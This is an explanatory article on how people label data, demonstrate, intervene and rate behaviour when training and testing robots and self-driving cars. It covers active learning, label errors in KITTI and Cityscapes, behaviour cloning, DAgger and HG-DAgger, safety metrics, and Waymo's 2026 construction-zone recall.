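# Human-in-the-loop training and testing of robots and self-driving cars

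## What do people do in the training and testing of robots and self-driving cars?

Human-in-the-loop training and testing means using people's judgments and actions to teach a robot or a self-driving car and to check what it has learned. People draw outlines around pedestrians in camera images, guide robot arms through a task, take the wheel when a test car makes a mistake, pick the better of two manoeuvres, and answer requests from driverless taxis. The survey *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* includes people in a machine's development, learning, evaluation and deployment phases, even if the machine ends up acting alone.

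It is harder to tell whether all this makes the machines safer, because "it works" can mean that a method raises a score in simulation, improves a real machine, or reduces harm to people. Simulation scores are easy to get, but a higher score doesn't guarantee less harm, and gathering evidence of less harm takes years and millions of miles.

### The machine and how it learns

The perception system is the part of a robot or car that turns camera, lidar or radar data into objects, positions and meanings. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that lidar measures distance with laser pulses and gives the shape of the scene, cameras pick up the text of signs and the colour of lights, and radar tracks speed through rain or fog. (Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities.) The policy is the part that turns what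 the machine senses into actions. A robot arm's policy might output a series of joint and gripper movements. A car's policy usually produces a trajectory, which is a timed path for the next few seconds. The trajectory sets both the side on which the car passes a traffic cone and its speed as it does so.

Some developers merge perception and policy into a single end-to-end driving model, trained to turn sensor data into a planned path. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo also trains its whole model at once, but the model still produces explicit representations of objects and road layouts as intermediate outputs, and a separate onboard layer checks each trajectory.

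Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce what a human expert did. The developers record what the machine sensed at each instant, *s*, and what the expert did, *a*. The policy π predicts an action from *s*, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to reduce the average difference between the predicted and recorded actions, for instance the mean of (π(*s*) − *a*)². The simplest form, behaviour cloning, consists only of this procedure. Nobody has to define good driving, but small errors can compound and carry the machine into situations that no expert ever recorded.

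Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy acts, a reward function returns a number, and training makes the actions that led to high totals more likely. The total covers a whole run, so braking now can be rewarded for a benefit that comes ten seconds later. Trial and error with a real car among road workers would be too dangerous, so Waymo does its reinforcement learning in a simulator, where the policy receives rewards and penalties. People still have to decide what earns a reward. They can easily specify a reward for avoiding collisions, but human feedback is most useful for goals that are harder to define, such as passing a worker considerately.

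### Where people come in

Suppose a self-driving car reaches a lane closed by cones, where a worker is waving traffic in a different direction from the lane markings. Real cases can be even more confusing. In January 2025, Futurism reported that a Waymo car had trouble with a construction worker who held a stop sign while waving an arm. The outlet thought a human driver would have managed easily, though one Reddit user pointed out that the worker was holding a big red stop sign.

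Long after the drive, an annotator goes through the recorded images or lidar points, marks the cones, the sign and the worker, and names the worker's arm gesture. *Fast Real-Time Pipeline for Robust Arm Gesture Recognition* (2025) uses eight gesture names. One of them, "CallToPass", fits the example well, since the left arm points out level while the right hand beckons. The ROADWork dataset of work-zone recordings covers more of the scene, with labels for objects and signs, descriptions of the scene and reconstructed driving paths, according to *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Road Construction Zones* (2026). Developers train the perception system on labelled data and hold some back to test it. Because labelling is expensive, many teams use active learning, in which annotators label only the cases where the model's confidence is low. Emami, Almeida and colleagues (2024) review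 the technique in *Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Safe and Ethical Autonomous Vehicles*.

People can demonstrate a task without labelling any objects. For example, a person drives up to the cones in a construction zone, slows down, watches the worker and steers around, and the recording includes the sensor data, the path and its timing. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Road Construction Zones* adds signals from the driver and the geometry of the work zone, so that a model can learn to predict the path a human would take. To demonstrate a task to a robot arm, a person typically moves the arm by hand or with a remote controller. Developers then use imitation learning to train models on these recordings. According to Waymo, it used to depend heavily on this kind of manual driving, but by December 2025 its driverless mileage far exceeded the manual data.

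In an intervention, a person takes control while the machine is acting. For example, if a car heads for a gap between two cones and the person on board grabs the wheel, the log records both the bad approach and the correction. Training this way focuses human effort where the policy is weak. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey of robot-arm research, describes systems in which the policy carries out most of the task and people correct it only around difficult states. However, some corrections should not be copied. The *ROVE* paper (2026), which presents a method for humanoid robots, treats takeovers as a mixture of good and bad behaviour, and cites work in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover made a robot's hand jump abruptly.

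People can also judge without touching the controls. A rater watches one clip in which the car at the cones waits for a second wave, and another in which it creeps forward at the first. The rater picks one clip or scores each, which produces a preference label. Many such labels can train a reward model, which assigns a number to behaviour that no human has watched, and reinforcement learning can use that number. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) lists several methods that gather human feedback on a policy's own trajectories. The raters' scores can also serve as a test result, without any training.

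A safety driver supervises a road test from inside the vehicle, watching both the road and the car, and takes over when needed. Each switch to manual driving is logged as a disengagement, and engineers can check the sensor data to see what the car was about to do. Under rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted on 28 April 2026, manufacturers must test with a safety driver before they test without one (Digital Policy Alert, *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2026).

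Once the safety driver has gone, a person elsewhere can still give remote assistance, meaning information or advice, while the vehicle keeps control. In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the industry's standard vocabulary, the first example is a driverless car that cannot get past unannounced road construction until a remote person supplies a new path. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates. Waymo's remote assistants see live camera feeds, which they can rewind, and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. A typical question is which lane the cones are meant to close, according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024). The car uses the answer immediately in its planning. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that the assistants respond to requests and do not watch the cars continuously. If a car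 fails to recognise a lane closure, the closure will not prompt it to request help.

That failure has happened on real roads, and when it does, reviewers reconstruct the event, look for its cause and decide what has to change. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes one such review. In April 2026 six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. The company's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until operational fixes were in place. On 18 May seven more cars, in the San Francisco Bay Area, drove between cones into lanes with active construction. A passenger in one May incident told CBS News that the car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights. The committee restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles through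 a software update. The first round of review had evidently missed something, since the cars in May failed in a different way, at cones instead of ramp signs.

### A way of teaching and a live safeguard

"Human in the loop" can refer to a person who helps train a machine, one who guards against its mistakes, or one who does both. Emami and colleagues imagine a car on a street where pedestrians cross wherever they like. When the car requests help, an operator overrides its action, and the operator's input also supplements the reward from which the car learns. The same intervention can prevent an accident and train the car, but each effect needs its own evidence. An experiment in which takeovers speed up learning does not show whether a bored supervisor would notice a hazard in time. A clean safety record with a supervisor aboard reflects the combined performance of the car and the person,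 so it does not show how the car would have done alone.

Of the boundaries between the SAE levels of driving automation, only the one between Levels 2 and 3 matters much here. According to the chart in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from an education campaign, "you are driving" at Levels 0 to 2 and you are not at Levels 3 to 5. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed at the same time, but the driver must supervise constantly, so reading the worker's wave remains the driver's job. SAE International is explicit that a driver who neglects the road is still the driver. At Level 3, a person must still drive when the system requests it. A driverless taxi, which is Level 4, works only under limited conditions, but within them it never requires anyone on board to take over. The levels describe the role a design assigns to the human, so a high level doesn't mean that a system drives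 well.

Waymo argues that miles driven with a human supervisor cannot replace driverless miles, because the supervisor may unconsciously prevent situations that would have exposed a fault. This is a fair point about what supervised tests can measure, though it also suits Waymo, whose rivals build up from driver assistance.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares a model's plan with a recording of a human driver, without carrying out the plan. Suppose the driver waited four seconds at the cones and then passed on the left. The model receives the recorded sensor data and proposes a trajectory, and the test measures how far it lies from the driver's. This is quick and repeatable, but the scores can be misleading. A plan that waits six seconds may be just as safe but score worse, while one that drifts slightly towards the worker scores well because the test resets the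 car to the recorded position before the drift can grow.

In a closed-loop test, the machine's actions change what happens next. If the car creeps forward, the simulated worker can step back or raise a hand, and the car must respond. Waymo compares open-loop testing to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but doesn't react to you. Closed-loop simulation needs a believable model of how people react, because doing well among badly simulated workers proves little. Researchers have begun to build closed-loop tests for work zones. One system, Dash2Sim, reconstructs the scenes from dashcam videos. A drive on a closed course or a public road is also a closed-loop test, with real reactions and real risks.

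### What "safer" can mean

Injury crashes are the primary measure of safety because they are the harm itself, but they are rare. Waymo reports about 271 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the vehicle) through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious or worse injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 55 fewer. That works out to about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Even at the human rate, one such crash happens about every 4.7 million miles, so a small test fleet could drive for years without its operators learning anything from this measure. The crash total also can't show which part of the training, human or otherwise, produced the reduction.

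Counting collisions of every severity gives an answer sooner than counting only serious ones. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), 6.1 million miles driven under trained operators were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the two mildest classes of event, which included simulated collisions. However, a count of all collisions gives a scraped mirror the same weight as a broken leg, so a lower count may not mean fewer serious injuries.

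Near misses are even more common. Researchers often picture a pyramid with fatal crashes at the tip and ordinary traffic encounters at the base, and they define the layer below crashes by timing. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) gives the two usual measures. Time-to-collision is the time left before two road users hit each other if neither changes course or speed. For example, a car 20 metres behind a stopped truck and closing at 10 metres a second has a time-to-collision of two seconds. Post-encroachment time is the gap between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. If the worker steps out of the car's path and the car reaches that spot 1.2 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. These measures can reveal a dangerous habit before anyone gets hurt, but linking them to injuries requires other data. As *From Lagging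 to Leading* (2026) explains, the validity of a substitute measure depends on whether it leads to the same conclusions as crash data would. That can differ between kinds of scene, so *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) matches the measures to the scenario. Hard braking, for example, is difficult to interpret because it may be a sign of late detection or may be what saved the worker.

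Interventions are a less direct measure of harm, because they depend on the person as much as on the machine. A nervous safety driver takes over more readily than a relaxed one, so the count changes even when the car is the same. California has dropped the general count. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old disengagement reports, which included precautionary and routine takeovers, gave no "meaningful safety insights". The state now wants reports of takeovers that respond to a malfunction or degradation of the automated system. Engineers can still study individual interventions to learn what went wrong in each.

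Task success is the standard measure in robot research, such as whether an arm places a cup or a car gets past a work zone. It shows how well the robot does the task as the experimenters defined it. Unless that definition rules it out, a car that gets past the zone by forcing a worker to jump aside also counts as successful.

Human ratings are the least direct measure of safety. They can capture things that no sensor records, such as whether the car's approach looked threatening to the worker, but raters may reward smooth motion and miss a hazard outside the frame. Many ratings do not concern safety at all. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues reviewed 195 papers on shared control, where a person and a robot act together. The most common measure in those papers was a questionnaire about how demanding the operator found the work. Samples were also small, with a median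 of ten participants among the studies that recruited more than a couple of people.

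## How do human labels teach a machine to see?

To pass the worker at the cones safely, a car must first detect the worker, and its perception system learns to do this from images in which people have marked the pedestrians. At each place in an image, a typical detector outputs a probability *p* that a pedestrian is there. Training computes a penalty for each output, commonly −ln *p* where an annotator marked a pedestrian and −ln(1 − *p*) where nobody did, and adjusts the detector's parameters to reduce the total. If *p* is 0.9 for a pedestrian, the penalty is 0.11 if the annotator marked that person and 2.30 if the annotator missed them. The missed label therefore trains the detector to be less likely to report people who look like that one.

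### From recordings to labels

Test cars record far more than anyone can label, and most of it is uneventful. Consecutive frames are almost identical, so a team usually takes only a few from each stretch of driving. It also searches the recording's metadata for night, rain or a particular city. The method in *Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) picks whole clips first and then key frames within them, because unusual situations make up only a small portion of the clips.

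In a camera image, the annotator draws a tight rectangle around each object. A lidar recording is a cloud of points in space, so the annotator fits a three-dimensional box around each object, setting its position, length, width, height and heading. A nearby truck appears as a dense outline, but a distant pedestrian may be only a handful of points, and the camera image often helps the annotator identify them.

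Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, split labelling into small tasks when they relabelled four public image datasets, including the street scenes of KITTI and Cityscapes. Three people in turn searched each image for one class of object and put a point on every example that still lacked one. Two people then drew or corrected a box around each point, and at least 11 voted on what the box contained. On KITTI, it took an average of 3.5 seconds to search an image for one class, 7.3 seconds to draw or correct a box and 2.0 seconds to vote. The whole project used 5,000 hours of work from a provider in India, which cost €22,500 at €4.50 an hour.

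Driving data also need labels that persist over time. If the worker appears in 40 successive frames, all 40 boxes should carry the same identity. Together they form a track, from which a model can learn how people move. Software can propose which boxes to link. In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) link two boxes in adjacent frames when their overlap, divided by the total space they cover, exceeds 0.5. If a car four metres long moves one metre between frames, the result is 3/5, or 0.6, so the boxes are linked. If it moves two metres, the result is 2/6, and the track breaks.

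Annotators often disagree about how to classify what they see, such as whether someone standing astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. The choice matters because a self-driving car predicts different movements for each. The Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 kept reclassifying her before the crash. Penquitt and colleagues keep the annotators' votes as a "soft label" rather than forcing a decision. If eight of 11 people choose pedestrian and three choose cyclist, the label is 0.73 pedestrian and 0.27 cyclist. If someone votes "can't solve", more people may be asked to vote.

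The wording of the question affects the answer too. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, an earlier study on KITTI, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) replaced "Is the object a pedestrian?" with two simpler questions, whether it was a real human and what the person was doing, and multiplied the results. If ten of 11 voters see a human and eight of 11 see someone standing or walking, the probability of a pedestrian is 0.91 × 0.73, or 0.66. In the 2026 project, showing voters a suggested class raised their agreement with it by about 17 percentage points for kitchen objects, but not for KITTI's road users.

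Robot arms need finer labels than cars do. A rectangle around a mug also takes in the table and whatever is behind it, so annotators outline the mug pixel by pixel or record its position and rotation in space. Sometimes they also mark where a gripper can hold it. A labelling error of two centimetres would hardly matter for a lorry, but it can make a gripper miss a handle. For mobile robots, annotators colour in the floor the robot can drive on and mark hazards such as stairs, cables and glass doors. Some labels describe events, such as when a grasp begins or whether the object slipped.

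### Letting the model choose

Active learning works in rounds. People label a starting set of images, and developers train a detector on it. The detector then processes the unlabelled images, and a formula scores each one by how uncertain the detector's output is. Annotators label the highest-scoring images, and the developers retrain the detector on the enlarged set before the next round.

A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). Suppose the detector gives a probability *p* of 0.5 that a dark shape beside a parked van is a pedestrian, and 0.99 for a figure on a crossing. Entropy is 1 bit at 0.5, 0.47 bits at 0.9 and 0.08 bits at 0.99, so the shape beside the van goes to an annotator.

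A high entropy may mean that the detector has more to learn, or only that the image is too blurred for anyone to read. In a 2020 NVIDIA study, *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues therefore trained several detectors and measured how much they disagreed. Their score is the entropy of the detectors' average probability minus the average of their individual entropies. If six detectors all output 0.5, the score is 1 − 1 = 0. If three output 0.9 and three output 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but each detector's own entropy is 0.47, so the score is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. A human label is more likely to resolve this kind of disagreement than uncertainty caused by a blurred image.

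The NVIDIA team started with 100,000 labelled images and added 200,000 at a time from a dataset of 847,000, choosing them either by disagreement (active learning) or at random. They measured how well the detector found labelled objects without false alarms using mean average precision, where 100 is perfect. After one round, active learning scored 70.9 overall against 67.7 for random choice, and 72.5 against 68.1 for detecting people. After three rounds, the overall scores were 69.5 and 69.2, and random choice was slightly ahead for detecting people. By then each method had used 700,000 images, so the two training sets were largely the same. A variant that could select difficult images more than once reached 73.2 with only 402,000 distinct images.

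Counting only images understates the labeling work that active learning requires, though, because a person has to draw each box. In a one-round comparison, the images selected by active learning had 4.77 million boxes, compared with 3.70 million for the randomly selected images.

Haussmann and colleagues also compared active learning with human experts, who picked useful images from night-time recordings. Each method selected 19,000 images, and the labelling times were within 5% of each other. The actively chosen images raised the detector's score for bicycles by 5.9 points, while the experts' images raised it by 1.4. For people, the gains were 3.3 and about 1. However, the test mixed images from both selections. On test images that only the experts had chosen, the gains for people were almost equal, at 1.35 and 1.28, though active learning kept a smaller lead for bicycles.

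Later results also depend on how the samples are selected. *HeAL3D* (Rivera, Prabhakaran and Lienkamp, 2025) added practical clues to the uncertainty score, such as an object's distance and how many lidar points it returns. On KITTI, a model trained on 24% of the samples performed as well as one trained on the fully labelled set.

Selecting training data by uncertainty did worse than selecting it at random in a newer NVIDIA study. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to choose ten-second clips for training an end-to-end driving model. With 4,000 added clips, choosing those with the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty, gave a composite driving score of 73.5, compared with 80.4 for random choice. Entropy also scored lower than random choice on avoiding at-fault collisions, 94.7 against 96.3. Choosing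 clips for variety gave a composite score of 83.6. The team's own method reached 84.3 by estimating how fast clips from each city improved the score and always drawing from the city with the largest expected gain.

One likely reason for the poor result is that the most uncertain clips resemble one another, a problem Haussmann and colleagues had already noted with consecutive video frames. Choosing clips for a planner is a different task from choosing images to label with boxes, so the newer result does not overturn the older one. It does suggest that a team should compare its selection method with random choice before relying on it.

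### What annotators miss

Active learning relies on annotators to label data correctly, but Kang and colleagues found that labels from leading commercial vendors often contained errors. Their software, Fixy, runs a trained detector over a lidar recording and looks for tracks that are missing from the human labels. It ranks these tracks by plausibility, using box sizes and speeds learned from existing labels, so a truck-sized box moving at a normal speed ranks high and a box that swells between frames ranks low. Experts then check the highest-ranked tracks.

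Researchers found errors in 32 of 46 scenes from a public dataset released by Lyft. In one 15-second scene from an internal dataset, a full manual check found 24 objects that the annotators had missed entirely, and Fixy had ranked 18 of them near the top. Fixy also flagged a motorcycle, close to the car and in view for less than a second, that both the vendor's annotators and the organisation's first audit had missed.

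In the 2025 KITTI study, Penquitt and colleagues relabelled 1,497 images in which the original annotators had marked 896 pedestrians. They found 156 pedestrians with badly fitting boxes and another 228 with no box. These counts exclude people less than 25 pixels tall and areas that the original annotators had marked "don't care". Including every tiny or doubtful figure raises the number of missing pedestrians to 683, while counting only large, clear ones lowers it to 42.

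The 2026 relabelling, which included the "don't care" areas, raised KITTI's count of pedestrians from 4,487 to 7,381 and of cyclists from 1,627 to 2,312. From a sample of images, expert reviewers estimated that the original labels lacked 41.5% of all visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes. Much of the KITTI figure reflects a deliberate decision to leave some areas unlabelled. The new labels still lacked 11.6% of objects in KITTI and 3.8% in Cityscapes. Boxes with the wrong class were far less common than missing boxes.

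Missing labels can make a detector look safer than it is. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 pedestrians, but the annotators labelled only 950. A detector finds 940 of the labelled pedestrians and 10 of the 50 unlabelled ones. Its measured recall, the share of labelled pedestrians it finds, is 940/950, or 98.9%. Its true recall is 950/1,000, or 95.0%. The detector missed 50 pedestrians, but the test records only 10 misses and counts the 10 unlabelled pedestrians the detector found as false alarms. The gap arises because annotators and detectors tend to miss the same people, those who are small, distant or half hidden. If the detector had found unlabelled pedestrians as reliably as labelled ones, measured and true recall would have been the same.

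Changing the labels can greatly change a detector's score. One detector that Penquitt and colleagues trained on KITTI's original labels scored 78.5 against those labels and 27.3 against the new ones. When they retrained three detectors on the new labels, scores against the new labels rose by 28 to 34 points and scores against the original labels fell by 36 to 44. The detectors had evidently learned the annotators' habits as well as the objects. On Cityscapes, where the original labels were more complete, retraining added at most 1.5 points. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that the ranking of detectors stays largely stable, but on KITTI a general-purpose model called Grounding DINO went from far behind the specially trained detectors to well ahead of them.

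These scores average over all classes, so they don't show how much the errors hurt the detection of pedestrians or cyclists. *When the City Teaches the Car* (2026) gives some evidence from automatic labelling, where roadside sensors supply the boxes. When simulated communication faults made the boxes less accurate, the detector trained on them lost the most accuracy on pedestrians. That makes sense, because a half-metre shift barely matters for a bus but can move a pedestrian's box off the person.

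Correcting a dataset can also make it worse. In the 2025 study, asking 11 people only whether a box held a pedestrian took about 38 seconds per box in total and introduced several hundred new errors, more than it removed. The most careful procedure took 125 seconds per box. Software can narrow the search for errors, but it missed up to 66% of them, mainly because it could only propose objects that a detector had already found. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) trains an error-finder on deliberately damaged labels and reports better results than existing tools on simulated and real errors.

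### From detection scores to collisions

Penquitt and colleagues measured how well detectors find objects, but didn't test how the detectors affect driving. To show that the corrected labels prevent collisions, someone would have to train one detector on the old labels and another on the new ones, put each in the same car and count the crashes. Other researchers have tested the link between how well a car detects objects and how well it drives.

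Ordinary detection scores can treat a missed pedestrian in the car's path like one behind a fence. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) instead measures how much detection errors would affect driving. In scenes where the two scores disagreed, people agreed with the new score 79% of the time. Agreement with human opinion does not show how often a car would crash, however. The score in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) penalises missed objects that the car could hit, but according to the paper, a good result does not guarantee a safe system.

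Closed-loop simulation can help test whether detection scores predict driving performance. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that ordinary detection scores correlated strongly with collision counts and overall driving scores in simulation. A planner-based measure correlated less strongly, at about 0.77, which is a reason not to rely on such measures alone. The experiment used only one planner, and another might depend on different details of a scene. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) compared a safety-oriented detection metric with the collision rate in closed-loop simulation. The paper addresses errors that ordinary scores can understate, such as a box that stops short of the side of an obstacle facing the car.

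*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tested braking directly by changing which parts of the camera image the detector examined, and the labels played no part in the comparison. The simulated cars drove 155 routes three times each, and the researchers counted a collision as preventable only if the car had enough time to brake. At 12 metres a second, that meant at least 2.4 seconds between the need to brake and the impact. The new method had two preventable collisions in 465 runs, and the alternatives had between five and eight. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, and the paper describes its result as evidence about braking behaviour, not driving safety.

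## Why is copying human experts not enough, and how do corrections help?

Once a car has detected the worker at the cones, it still needs a policy for driving past. A policy trained by behaviour cloning can closely match the recordings of human drivers and still drive badly. If it steers slightly too far left on the approach, the car ends up nearer the cones than any recorded driver was. The training data include few examples from there, so the next action is likely to be worse. That action takes the car even further from the recordings, a problem researchers call compounding error.

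A policy's actions change what it senses next, so its errors can build up, whereas an object detector that misses a pedestrian in one photograph still gets the same next photograph. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, therefore warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success in a closed loop, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the machine reaches. Open-loop tests cannot reveal the problem because they never let a drift grow.

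### How quickly mistakes add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost of cloning can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a drive has T steps, each with a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). The policy's error rate, ε, is how often it picks a different action from the expert in the states the expert visits. Until its first mistake, the policy follows the expert's path, so the chance that the first mistake comes at a given step is at most the error rate at that step. In the worst case, every step after the mistake has a cost of 1, which adds at most T. Over T steps, the expected extra cost is therefore at most T × ε × T, or T²ε.

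For a drive of T = 100 steps and an error rate of ε = 0.01, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100. That is already the maximum total cost of a 100-step drive, so the bound guarantees nothing, even though the policy copies the expert correctly 99% of the time. If its mistakes were independent, 63% of drives would contain at least one.

On most roads, a driver who drifts can steer back. To account for this, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes every action after it. Their proof compares a series of imaginary drives, each T steps long. The expert drives all of the first, and in each later drive the policy takes one more step before the expert takes over, until the policy drives all T steps. Each drive therefore replaces one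 more of the expert's actions with the policy's, in a state that the policy reached. If the policy disagrees with the expert in those states with an average probability of ε, each replacement adds at most uε to the total cost on average, and T replacements add at most uTε. With u = 2, T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the added cost is at most 2.

The drop from 100 to 2 is not necessarily a fifty-fold improvement, because ε measures different things in the two bounds. In T²ε it is the error rate in the states the expert visits, and in uTε it is the error rate in the states the policy itself visits. A cloned policy that errs 1% of the time on the expert's path might err 30% of the time after leaving it, which would make the uTε bound 60. To get the benefit, developers have to make the policy accurate in the states it reaches by itself. The bound also depends on how much harm one wrong action can do, which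 is what u measures. Drifting within a wide lane does little harm, but beside a cliff one wrong action could ruin nearly all the rest of the drive. If u rises to 100, the bound returns to 100 even with a 1% error rate.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), to collect expert actions in the policy's own states. In its simplest form it works like this:

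1. The expert performs the task, and the developers train a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy performs the task, and the system records the states it reaches.
3. For each of those states, the expert supplies the action that they would have taken.
4. The developers add these pairs to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

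In another version, the machine carries out the expert's action with probability β at each step, and the policy's action otherwise. β starts high and shrinks from round to round, so that a poor early policy doesn't fill the dataset with states that later policies will never reach.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant that doesn't grow with T. Here ε is the error of the single policy that best fits all the data collected. If no available policy can fit the expert's corrections, ε stays high and the guarantee is weak. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and neural networks generally don't have such a loss. For modern policies, the theorem therefore gives reason to expect DAgger to help but doesn't guarantee it.

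Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A human steered with a joystick, and a linear model learned to choose the steering five times a second from a shrunken game image. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds of training and never fell off after 15. An earlier interactive method still averaged about two falls a lap after 20 rounds.

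What the demonstrations lacked is clearer in a second game, Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because no example showed how to get free. DAgger's later rounds included those positions, and the player learned to escape. It travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of 4,200 to 4,300. Falls and distance measure success at a game. A kart falling off the track resembles a car leaving the road, but the game puts the kart back in the middle.

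### Letting the person decide when to take over

A real car can't be reset this way, and DAgger has a partly trained policy drive it. DAgger is also awkward for the human expert. After the first round of the kart experiment, the expert kept indicating the correct steering while the policy controlled the kart. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people steer by turning the wheel, watching how the car responds and adjusting. If the car doesn't respond to the wheel, drivers can't tell whether a correction was too small or too large, and their recorded actions may not be what they would do when in control.

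Mixing the expert's commands with the policy's can make the car harder to control. If the system chooses between them at random at every step, the expert feels something like a delay in the steering and may respond by turning harder. Pilots can make an aircraft oscillate by overcorrecting in this way. A larger β gives the expert more control and makes training safer, but it also makes the data more like that of ordinary cloning. At β = 1, the expert does all the driving, so the policy never encounters the situations its own mistakes would lead to.

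In HG-DAgger, or human-gated DAgger, the policy drives until the human judges that the car has entered an unsafe state. The human then takes over, steers back to safety without interruption, and returns control. The system adds only the human's actions during these recoveries to the dataset, and the developers retrain the policy after each round. The data still come from states that the policy reached, but a person in full control produced every recorded action.

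Kelly and colleagues compared cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger on a two-lane, one-way road with a stationary car about every 30 metres. The policy had to weave between the cars. It was given its position, heading, speed and distances to lane edges and obstacles, so the experiment did not test perception. All three methods started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 expert actions, and then trained on about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily, measured by collisions and road departures per metre. DAgger became less stable in later rounds, when the human had less control. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the apparent lag had begun to spoil the human's labels, but they didn't test that explanation directly.

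Kelly and colleagues repeated the comparison with a real car and simulated obstacles. One person, who could see the virtual cars, drove with an auxiliary wheel and pedals while a safety driver monitored the vehicle. Across five obstacle layouts, the cloned policy had one collision and six road departures, the DAgger policy had one of each, and the HG-DAgger policy had none. Studies in this literature rarely count collisions, though these were only with virtual cars. Going by the published rates, the cloned and DAgger policies each covered only about a kilometre. A difference of one collision over that distance could easily be chance, and the team says the data are too limited for firm statistical conclusions. The six departures are somewhat stronger evidence against plain cloning.

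The timing of people's takeovers also helped to identify states where the trained policy was dangerous. The policy consisted of several neural networks, and the system measured "doubt" by how much their outputs differed. It logged the doubt at each takeover and set a threshold at the average of the last quarter of the log. In simulation, the trained policy collided about 12 times as often per metre when it started in states above the threshold as when it started in states below it. Kelly and colleagues proposed using the threshold to pass control to a more cautious controller.

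HG-DAgger depends on a person who can recognise danger and act in time. A driver who takes over late may record a good recovery, but from a situation that was already unsafe for passengers. If the driver never notices the hazard, no correction is recorded.

### Making a few corrections count

As a policy improves, takeovers become rare and corrections make up a small share of the data. Suppose a log contains 950 steps in which the policy drove acceptably and 50 in which a person corrected it. If every step counts equally, the corrections have only 5% of the total weight, and the policy can reach a low average error while fitting them poorly. One remedy is to multiply each step's squared error by a weight *w*, so that training reduces the sum of *w*(π(*s*) − *a*)². If *w* is 19 for corrected steps and 1 for the others, the corrections have a weight of 50 × 19 = 950, which is half the total.

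Intervention-weighted regression takes this approach. *From Learning to Mastery* groups it with methods in which operators take control in high-risk situations and steer the machine to safer states. According to *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), Sirius, a system for robots in deployment, treats each takeover both as a corrective label and as evidence of how far the person trusted the robot, and reweights the collected data for the next round of training. If someone takes over, the robot's last few actions are poor examples to copy. A long stretch without a takeover suggests approval, though the person may simply not have been watching.

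Weighting magnifies bad corrections along with good ones. With a weight of 19, one clumsy jerk of the wheel counts as much as 19 ordinary steps, and such jerks are most likely when the human takes over. A higher weight also adds no information. If all 50 corrections come from the same junction, the policy will learn that junction well but may not improve at others.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Human Driving*, had the same shortage of examples in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their base driving models managed most straight roads, so people intervened mainly at junctions and turns, and the team used data augmentation to compensate. The recordings covered eight simulated towns and 16 combinations of weather and daylight, and the human drivers used a keyboard. In one example, the model steered at −0.16 and the human corrected it to −0.34.

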